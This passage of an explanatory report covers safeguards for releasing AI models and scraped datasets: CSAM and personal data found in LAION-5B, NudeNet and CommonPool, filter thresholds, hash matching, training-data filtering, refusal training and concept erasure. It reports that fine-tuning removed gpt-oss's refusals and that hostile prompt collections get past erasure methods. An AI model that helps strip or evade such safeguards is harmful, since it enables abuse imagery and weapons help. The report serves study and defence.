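# Moderation Pipelines and Regulatory Oversight as Safeguards for Releasing Language Models, Image Generators and Scraped Datasets

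## What release safeguards are and what they guard against

A release safeguard is any measure meant to limit the misuse of an AI model or dataset that others can access. Engineers apply some safeguards long before release, by removing harmful material from a model's training data. Other safeguards act each time a user types a request. Safeguards apply to language models, image generators, and the web datasets developers use to build both.

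### Models, weights and scraped datasets

A language model produces text in reply to text, for example to answer questions, translate or write computer code. An image generator produces a picture from a written description or alters a picture that the user supplies. Both learn from examples. During training, software runs many texts or images through the model and, after each mistake, adjusts a very large set of numbers inside it, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers and change it.

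The first stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples to change what it does, such as teaching it to read medical scans.

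Fine-tuning needs much less computing power than pre-training. A developer can fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else who has the weights can fine-tune it again until it complies. Much of the debate over how to release models stems from this.

The examples come largely from the web. A scraped dataset is a collection of text, images or links that a program has gathered automatically, usually too large for anyone to look through by hand. CommonPool, published in April 2023, holds 12.8 billion images with captions. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025), CommonPool's makers started with copies of the web that the nonprofit Common Crawl had stored between 2014 and 2022, extracted the address of each image and the text attached to it, and downloaded 16.8 billion images. They ran automatic filters for sexual and other offensive material,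 marked the position of every face a detector found, and removed images that also appear in the tests researchers use to grade models.

CommonPool's makers published it as a table of links and captions. Each user's computer downloads the images from those links and blurs the faces unless the user turns blurring off. The makers intended CommonPool for academic research, but the table's licence allows commercial use. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded CommonPool and its sister datasets 2.2 million times.

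### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI models into six levels of release instead of the usual two, open and closed. The levels are based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What control the developer keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Complete | Google's Imagen |
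| Gradual or staged | Use a smaller or more limited version first, fuller ones later | The timing: the developer can look for misuse before the next stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into an app or website | Filters, user accounts, the power to cut someone off | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based, through a programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tune | The same, with caps on the number of requests and a record of each customer's activity | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
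| Downloadable | Run and change the model on their own computers | A say in who downloads it first, and a licence that is hard to enforce | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, with the training data and code as well | At most a licence | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Control drops sharply between the fourth row and the fifth. A hosted model, whether used through an app or an API, runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can fix a flaw for every user at once. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, the developer cannot make users install the fix or take the model back. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle to casual misusers, but a determined person can keep a copy or post it elsewhere.

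A developer can also gate a release by limiting it to people it has approved. Gating works tolerably well for a hosted model, because the company can withdraw access, but much less well for a downloadable one, because any approved person can pass the files on. A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, planning to release the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

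Closed release is not obviously better, though. Solaiman gives equal attention to its drawbacks, which are that a few rich companies decide what the models do and outside researchers cannot examine them properly. Open weights let people adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, or run it without sending private data to anyone. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent tests.

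Who can use a model also depends on more than its level of release. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds three considerations, resourcing, usability and utility, which roughly mean whether people can afford to run the model, whether they can operate it, and whether it does anything they need. Someone with a laptop may be unable to run a huge model with public weights, while millions of people with no technical skill can use a hosted one through a simple chat window.

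OpenAI set the early precedent for a cautious release with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 it announced four sizes of the model but released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to fabricate news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. Two larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four research institutions partnered with OpenAI to study GPT-2, and OpenAI's staff monitored online forums for misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported some discussion of misuse but minimal evidence of actual misuse, though they acknowledged that they could hardly observe state-backed groups. The delay gained time but little else, because other researchers had reproduced GPT-2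 before it ended, and one group had published its version.

### The harms

The gravest harm that safeguards target is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), real or generated. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to get it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Later in 2026, the IWF called on the EU to act because it had found more AI-generated images in six months than in the whole of 2025 (IWF, 2026). The counts were 6,310 and 4,512, excluding videos, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). These counts depend partly on where and how hard the IWF looks, so the true rate of growth could be higher or lower. There is firmer evidence about which tools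 are used. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common means of making this material, and a filter on a company's own website has no effect on those.

A non-consensual intimate image is a sexual or nude image of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. AI tools can now produce one from an ordinary photograph of a clothed person, a process called nudification. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated such images of them. The vast majority of nudification apps explicitly target women, and schools have reported pupils using them on classmates. Better figures are scarce, partly because embarrassment and fear of further harm keep people from reporting.

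Users might make weapons or carry out cyberattacks with a model's help. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. There is already strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers use AI in cyberattacks. Safeguards against this are hard to design because a question about a software flaw may come from an attacker or from the engineer who has to repair it.

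Release can also expose private data. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool, and estimated that at least 136,000 of its images show somebody's résumé. They also estimated that the face detector had missed at least 100 million images of real faces. A model trained on such data may reproduce some of it. Researchers had already extracted personal information that ChatGPT had memorised from its training data.

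### Who can act, and where

A developer that adds a filter voluntarily can also weaken or remove it. In this report, oversight means that someone outside the company has the power to require a safeguard, check it or punish its failure. Regulators used such powers in response to the sexualised images that people made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The EU has gone further by banning image generators released without certain safeguards.

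Most release safeguards are still voluntary. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks for testing and restricting their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to require such practices by law. South Korea's Basic Act on AI, for instance, introduces rules on disclosure, labelling and evaluation before deployment.

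Whoever imposes it, a safeguard has to act somewhere. There are seven main points:

- **Data:** the developer, or the publisher of a dataset, can remove illegal, private or dangerous material before anyone trains on it.
- **Model:** the developer can train the model to refuse, or try to suppress an ability altogether.
- **Request:** a filter can check what the user asks before the model answers.
- **Output:** a filter can check the text or picture before the user sees it.
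- **Access:** the developer can require an account, cap the number of requests, admit only approved users, or ban someone.
- **Hosting site:** a website that distributes models, such as Hugging Face or GitHub, can take down those that people have modified for harmful purposes.
- **Regulator:** a public authority can demand tests before release, or order changes and impose penalties afterwards.

A moderation pipeline is the set of automatic and human checks on data, requests and outputs. The request and output checks depend on hosting, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave them out. Safeguards for these models therefore depend much more on the data and the training.

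Developers usually stack several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If a request filter misses one prohibited request in ten, an output filter misses one in ten of the resulting answers, and the two fail independently, only one prohibited request in a hundred succeeds. But the failures may not be independent. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn got through several of them.

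### Thresholds and errors

Most of these filters rely on a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as allowed and prohibited. The classifier typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the filter blocks an input. Google's lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains this with a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. Both emails go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95.

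A false positive is harmless content that the filter blocks, and a false negative is prohibited content that it lets through. Tightening a filter means lowering its threshold, the score above which it blocks content. This reduces false negatives but increases false positives, because the scores of harmless and prohibited content overlap. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. For example, a doctor's blunt question about a poison may well score higher than a poisoner's careful one, so a filter strict enough to block the poisoner would also block the doctor.

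The trade-off between stopping prohibited requests and allowing harmless ones is harsher when prohibited requests are rare. In a hypothetical million requests, 100 are prohibited, and a filter catches 95 of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 9,999 harmless requests, and fewer than one block in a hundred is correct. If the company raises the threshold so that the filter blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests but catches only 80 prohibited ones, about 9,000 more harmless requests go through, as do 15 more prohibited ones. That change is probably an improvement if the 15 requests are for rude jokes, but plainly not if they are for CSAM.

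The classifier also cannot determine what should be prohibited. Solaiman notes that a technical filter may be unable to tell sexual content from other nudity, or consensual images from non-consensual ones, and that blocking sensitive topics can exclude whole groups whose identity is the topic.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier, which may cost more. CommonPool's makers compared the face detector they used with a commercial one from Amazon. Theirs missed about 9% of faces, while Amazon's missed 6%. About 24% of the things theirs marked as faces were not faces, compared with 14% for Amazon's. Hong and colleagues suggest that the makers plausibly used their detector anyway because it was efficient and free.

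## Cleaning scraped datasets before they are published

The people who build a web-scale dataset do most of their cleaning while they assemble it. For example, the German nonprofit LAION filtered LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion image links with captions, for illegal material before releasing it in 2022. An outside audit still found links to child sexual abuse material in the dataset, parts of which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion.

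### From crawl to dataset

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont et al., 2022) started from Common Crawl, the archive also used for CommonPool. Many images on web pages carry alt-text, a short description that screen readers can read aloud to people who cannot see the picture. LAION's software collected the address of every image with alt-text and treated the alt-text as its caption. This takes little effort, but it finds only images that somebody has described, and some of the descriptions are product tags or keywords for search engines. It also favours a few large sites. The research project Knowing Machines counted nearly 155 million image-caption pairs from Pinterest, about one in every forty.

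About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the images. The software dropped captions of fewer than five characters, files smaller than 5 kilobytes, duplicates, and files that might be malicious. None of these checks filtered images by what they showed.

The next step used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image or a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP so that a picture and a fitting caption get vectors that point in similar directions. If u is the image's vector and v is the caption's, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

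cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images. But this only tests whether the caption fits the picture, so an illegal image with an accurate caption passes.

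LAION therefore filtered separately for content. It used the CLIP vectors to find and remove images that looked illegal, and ran classifiers for sexual and otherwise offensive images. It mostly tagged the images these classifiers flagged instead of deleting them, partly so that researchers could study how to clean datasets. The classifier for sexual content flagged 3% of the images. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that harmful images were likely to get through and that the filters would wrongly remove harmless ones. They advised against using the dataset for anything but academic research.

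Tagging images in a dataset protects people only if those who train models on it act on the tags. David Thiel, who led a later audit of LAION-5B, said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset that included images tagged as sexual.

Like CommonPool's makers, LAION published a table of links, captions and scores, so it did not have to distribute the pictures itself. But anyone who downloaded the pictures received the illegal ones too. The dataset also shrinks as the linked pages disappear, which makes it hard to find out later what a model was trained on.

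### Matching fingerprints

Hash matching is the standard way to find known illegal files. Software reduces each file to a short fingerprint, or hash, and checks it against a list that a child protection organisation maintains. Nobody has to open the file, which matters because most American researchers may not legally view CSAM, even to confirm what it is.

A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. It almost never flags the wrong file, but it misses copies that somebody has resized or saved in another format. Perceptual hashing, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, gives similar-looking pictures similar hashes, and the software reports a match when two hashes are close enough. This method can find altered copies, but it makes more mistakes, and someone has to set the threshold for a match.

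Neither kind of matching can detect new material, such as a photograph that no analyst has seen or a newly generated image. An image is listed only after someone has found it and an organisation has assessed it and recorded its fingerprint. A classifier can estimate whether an unknown image is CSAM, but a person needs to check the estimate.

The accuracy of perceptual hashing is also less certain than official figures suggest. In 2023, the European Commission put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced that number to a 2019 report in which one of PhotoDNA's creators gave it without explaining how he arrived at it. In their own tests, they found pairs of different-looking images with very close PhotoDNA fingerprints after computing only about 25,000 to 131,000 fingerprints,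 depending on the threshold. They also reported high rates of missed matches.

Even the official error rate of one in 50 billion would allow many false matches at web scale. Checking 5.85 billion images against a list of one million fingerprints takes 5.85 quadrillion comparisons. If the rate applies to each comparison, the check would produce about 117,000 false matches.

### The audit of LAION-5B

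LAION's engineers had known since at least 2021 that their data might contain CSAM. The lead engineer wrote in a public chat that they had tried to remove such images but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In August 2022, someone reported a suspicious caption to Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of the dataset. Seven months later, a LAION-5B engineer replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry.

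Thiel began his audit in September 2023 after a tip from another researcher. He was then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online harms. PhotoDNA's online service accepted five requests a second by default, and at that rate checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years. He instead selected the entries that seemed most likely to be illegal and sent their links to the service, so his team never downloaded or viewed the images.

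Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined this with three other methods. His team searched for entries related to the confirmed ones, ran a classifier to look for images not on any list, and compared cryptographic hashes with those held by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity allowed to view such material, checked many of the results.

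The audit found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside checks validated 1,008 of them. Thiel considered this a significant undercount because about 30% of the links he tried no longer worked, the lists of known images were incomplete, and the classifiers that guided the search made errors. His gut feeling, he said, was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

Thiel thought LAION had made a real but inadequate attempt to filter its dataset. It had relied on keywords and its own image analysis, apparently without consulting a child safety organisation. He argued that such an organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image during the crawl. That is probably an overstatement, since perceptual hashes miss some altered copies, but hash matching would clearly have caught many of the images that the audit later found by the same method.

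### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before Stanford published them, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. An earlier private warning would have let LAION act sooner.

Deleting only the bad links from the dataset would have let anyone with an old copy compare the two versions and obtain a list of links to illegal images. Thiel had started the project hoping to remove the images and restore the datasets, but this problem persuaded him that the datasets would have to be substantially rebuilt or taken out of distribution.

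LAION solved this by also removing millions of harmless pairs. It published Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, after working with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford. The two charities supplied 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied more. In early 2023, LAION had recorded a cryptographic hash of every image to guard against someone later swapping the picture behind a link, so it could match those hashes against the new lists without opening any files, even where links had died.

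The matches led LAION to remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford's report, according to LAION (2024). It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. It then produced two versions, both open only to people who state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research:

- **Re-LAION-5B research** leaves out about 65 million pairs, using a combination of keyword filters and a high score for sexual content.
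- **Re-LAION-5B research-safe** leaves out about 176 million pairs, including most of the sexual images.

LAION called 2,236 an upper bound and said the figure refuted claims of many thousands of CSAM links. It probably overstates how many links still worked, because charities try to get known images taken down. But it is a weak bound on what LAION-5B originally contained, because it covers only images that the partners already knew about and that matched LAION's exact fingerprints. It leaves out altered copies and anything nobody had yet found.

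### Copies and finished models

By the time LAION withdrew the dataset, people had put copies on several sites and downloaded others to private computers. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes how hard it is to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the images. LAION recommends that holders of old copies compare them with Re-LAION-5B and delete everything missing from the new version, but it has no way to make them do so.

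Deleting a dataset does not change a model already trained on it, because the model runs without the images. Thiel estimated that people had probably built thousands of models from Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them specialised in explicit images. He thought most of the harm now lay in these models and recommended that websites stop distributing those without safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which released Stable Diffusion 1.5, later removed it from Hugging Face. People who already had the weights could keep using them.

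It is unclear how much the illegal images contributed to what these models can do. According to Thiel's report, they probably had some influence, but a model can also produce CSAM by combining what it has learned from legal images. If that is the main route, removing a few thousand links will not remove the ability, which is why some developers filter far more broadly to change what a model can do. There is still a strong reason to remove the links, because the images show real victims and repeated copies of an image make a model more likely to reproduce a particular child's likeness.

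LAION was also easier to audit than most developers because it had published its data. Thiel suspected that other generators had the same problem to varying degrees. Outsiders usually cannot check this, though EU law now requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data.

### NudeNet

Fortune (2023) pointed out that other public datasets might also contain child sexual abuse images, since Stanford had scanned only LAION's data. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* confirmed this for NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers use NudeNet to build moderation tools that detect nudity.

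Using image matching and manual review, the charity found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be CSAM or other abusive images of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom it or others had already identified. It did not search for material new to it, so the total is again a minimum. Roughly one NudeNet image in a thousand was on the charity's list, compared with one LAION-5B link in 2.6 million. The categories differ somewhat, but a dataset of nude images collected from such sites needs closer checking than a general crawl.

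NudeNet had been available on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, since June 2019. The site no longer offers the images that the charity identified, but copies downloaded over those six years remain. The charity also found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier, whose training data included illegal files that those 29 research teams may never have held themselves.

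The charity recommended that research ethics boards ask where a project's data comes from, and some AI conferences now ask authors about safeguards for scraped data.

### Personal data in CommonPool

Hash lists don't work for personal data, because nobody keeps hashes of every résumé or passport posted online. Whoever cleans the dataset has to recognise the type of document instead. To test how well CommonPool's makers had done this, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 12.8 million of its 12.8 billion entries in April 2025.

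To find résumés, they extracted the text inside each image and searched it for terms such as "curriculum vitae". They retrieved 3,634 of the matching images and inspected them by hand; 805 were legible and not obviously fake. For 168 of these, they found an online profile or news article that shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title and a university.

The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 résumés found in it correspond to about 168,000 in total. A different random sample would have given a slightly different count, so the reported figure of at least 136,000 is the low end of a range that reaches 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search terms missed some résumés and not everyone has a public profile. Some résumés disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

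The makers estimated the number of images with unblurred faces from a smaller sample of 100,000 images. Amazon's face detector found faces in 1,445 images where the makers' detector had found none. On inspection, 854 of these showed real people, 357 showed drawings, and 234 showed no face at all. Scaling up the 854 gives their estimate of 100 million images, or up to 119 million allowing for chance. The estimate is a minimum because Amazon's detector also misses faces. However, most of the unblurred faces were smaller than 400 pixels in area and may be hard to recognise. The missed faces were on average darker and, according to Amazon's software, younger than those the makers' detector caught.

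Blurring faces also doesn't remove information stored with the picture. Cameras can record where a photograph was taken, and CommonPool's download tool extracts these records. In a sample of 5,000 images with location data, 28.6% had precise coordinates.

A person can ask to have their entry removed from a dataset, but first has to know that it exists. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the image was responsible. Removing an image from its website does not delete copies people have already downloaded. By April 2025, 21.4% of the sampled CommonPool links had stopped working, about a fifth of them because the website refused access. All of those images were available when the makers assembled CommonPool, so anyone who downloaded them then may still have copies, and the captions remain in the public table.

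### CSAM in companies' training data

Companies also scan data they never publish. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (January 2026) reported that Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of child sexual abuse images in its training data in 2025. Amazon had removed the images before training its models, but child safety officials complained that it had not told them where the images came from.

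Reports to NCMEC about generative AI misled the public because the reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it for an AI-generated image, a user's request for one, or a real photograph found in training data. NCMEC received 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, and newspapers described a surge in AI-generated abuse images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn pointed out that Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports and had said that none concerned AI-generated material, and she asked NCMEC to change the form. NCMEC replied that it was working on more detailed reporting, but that Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their hashes.

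Most of the images turned out not to be CSAM either. According to figures Amazon later published for the whole of 2025, it scanned billions of items from the public web and flagged, removed and reported 1,098,047 of them. Staff reviewed these and found that 4,376 were CSAM and the other 99.6% were false positives. Amazon withdrew the reports of the false positives and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images. It had set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything, and says it has since greatly reduced the false positive rate.

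That threshold was defensible for cleaning, because a developer loses very little by discarding a million harmless images out of billions. It was a poor threshold for reporting, because NCMEC has to process each report and the police may have to act on it. Amazon could have removed everything its scanner flagged and reported only what a person had confirmed.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now separates AI-related reports by category. It counted 1.5 million in 2025, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon and contained nothing investigators could use. Other companies filed more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data. That count reflects what other developers found better than the 1.5 million total does, but it depends on which companies scan their data and how carefully they check the results.

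### What filters remove by mistake

The research version of Re-LAION-5B omits about 29,000 image-text pairs for every suspected CSAM link that LAION removed. LAION says this does not significantly affect the dataset's scale, and the loss is only about 1%. But even a small loss can fall heavily on one subject, because filters do not choose pictures at random. The images that a nudity classifier wrongly flags may well include a disproportionate share of medical photographs, paintings and pictures of breastfeeding.

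Filters for sensitive words pose a similar risk to minorities. Hong and colleagues found 22 entries in their sample that gave a person's name and identified them as LGBTQ+. Eight came from news sites, including one about a high school student who had given an interview and supplied the photograph. The student had probably agreed to appear in an article but not to help train AI models, which is a privacy reason to remove the entry. But a filter that deleted every caption mentioning sexual orientation would also delete much of what gay people have written about themselves, and a model trained on the rest would learn less about them.

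Tagging avoids this loss by letting each user decide what to exclude, but it leaves the sensitive material in circulation. Blurring removes less than deletion, and CommonPool's makers found that models trained on blurred and unblurred faces performed similarly on their tests. Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that filtering out personal information may lead a model to memorise more of what the filter misses.

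## Removing harmful abilities from a model before release

Developers also filter training data to limit what a model can do. Such a filter must remove even lawful material that could teach the model the unwanted ability. Developers can instead change the model after pre-training, by teaching it to refuse certain requests or by erasing a concept such as nudity from an image generator. All three methods put the safeguard into the weights, so every downloaded copy includes it, but they differ greatly in how well they withstand fine-tuning.

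### Filtering an image generator's training data

OpenAI filtered the training images for DALL-E 2, an image generator it announced in April 2022. *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations*, a company blog post from that June, explains that OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise violent and sexual images and removed those they flagged. OpenAI chose strict thresholds, even though they also removed many harmless images, because it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget what it has learned.

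The filter removed a larger share of the pictures of women than of men. As a result, when the prompt did not specify a sex, a model trained on the filtered images showed men more often than a model trained on the full set did. OpenAI suggested that the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased.

OpenAI corrected this by reweighting, which makes some images count for more during training. It trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. If the classifier assigned a high probability to "unfiltered", the filter had removed many similar images, so OpenAI gave the remaining ones more weight. For example, if a filter removed half of all pictures of women in offices, each remaining picture would count about twice. Reweighting brought the ratio of men to women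 close to that of the original data, which may itself have favoured men. It cannot help much where a filter has removed almost every image of some kind.

Stability AI filtered training data more strictly for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. It dropped images from its subset of LAION-5B if a classifier gave them even a low score for sexual content. This also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. In December, Stability AI released version 2.1, trained further with a much looser filter. Users could also keep using version 1.5, so the stricter filter did little to stop misuse.

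### Filtering a language model's training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep models from learning things that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained language models from scratch, some on the full data and some on data without texts about these subjects. To avoid working with dangerous information, they measured the models' knowledge of related but fairly harmless facts, such as which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells.

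The filter has two stages. The first keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. A small classifier then checks the rest, so an ordinary medical article that mentions pathogens can stay in. About 92% of documents never reach the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and deletes every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

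Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that never shows the model the options side by side.

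The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. They did somewhat better on the repaired multiple-choice test, though still worse than the unfiltered model. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no loss of ability outside biology. But these models were small and much less capable than the best models of their time. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

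The researchers also added false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping this would work better than only filtering out the real information. It did not, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

Filtering seems to work better against some harms than others. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at removing knowledge than tendencies. A precise laboratory fact appears in few documents, and a model that has never seen it cannot easily work it out. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no particular fact, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. This is still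 a hypothesis, but it fits what both groups found.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight language model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot filtered material on cyberattacks out of the texts and simulated tasks used to train the model. British and American government testers had found that the previous model, Kimi K3, helped with attacks on software without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

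Moonshot then ran its own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3.

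Two things probably made the effect so much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned in pre-training. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep and improve.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that were more capable of cyberattacks than existing open models. By its own figures it succeeded, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's and would have scored above it if the harmful abilities had not been removed. However, Moonshot's figures don't show how the released model would score after someone else fine-tuned it for hacking.

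### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training is much cheaper than filtering because a developer can apply it to a finished model. The simplest form is fine-tuning the model on prohibited requests paired with polite refusals. Another form is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and is rewarded for those that follow the developer's rules.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes how it responds but may leave its knowledge intact. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss, an open-weight language model it released in August 2025, to refuse such requests. On a test about the stages of making a biological weapon, the model scored zero because it refused every question. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI then trained a copy to comply. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%,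 and it kept its general abilities. After further training in biology, it scored above OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts on the same test.

Some methods try to suppress the knowledge itself. In circuit breaking, for example, engineers fine-tune a model so that text on an unwanted subject scrambles its internal signals, while the signals for other text stay the same. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, this worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody altered the model. It did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the answer options were hidden.

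### Erasing a concept from an image generator

Concept erasure works in a similar way on image generators. Most of these are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many steps. At each step, the model predicts which part of the current picture is noise, and the software removes some of that noise. The model bases its prediction on both the noisy picture and the user's description, so the description shapes the final picture.

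A widely used method from 2023, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), changes the prediction for one concept. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tune a second copy until its prediction for the unwanted concept matches this target:

target = ε(z, ∅, t) − η [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, ∅, t)]

Here ε is the original model's noise prediction, z is the noisy picture at step t, c is the unwanted concept, and ∅ is an empty description. The part in square brackets is how much the concept changes the prediction. ESD starts from the prediction for the empty description and subtracts that change, multiplied by a strength η that the engineers choose.

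Suppose one number in the original model's prediction is 2 for an empty description and 5 for "nudity", so the concept adds 3. With η set to 1, the target is 2 − 3 = −1, so the new model moves as far away from nudity as the original moved towards it. With η set to 0, the target would be 2, the same as for an empty description.

An empty description contains nothing about the scene, so pushing "nudity" towards it can also change the person's pose or the background, and can damage related concepts such as "person". Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, address this with a method called PAIR. They generated pictures of nude people and used an image editor to make a clothed version of each, keeping the rest of the scene the same. Their formula has the same form as ESD's, but the clothed version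 replaces the empty description. PAIR also trains only 0.05% as many parameters as the model contains, compared with about 95% for ESD.

PAIR was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model from 2022, and compared with several older methods, including ESD and a faster one called RECE. The table shows how often each version of the model produced nudity, first for ordinary prompts that tend to cause it and then for three collections of prompts designed to defeat safeguards.

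| Prompts | Original model | ESD | RECE | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.0% | 8.0% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Hostile, UD collection | 70.5% | 12.6% | 3.2% | 7.4% |
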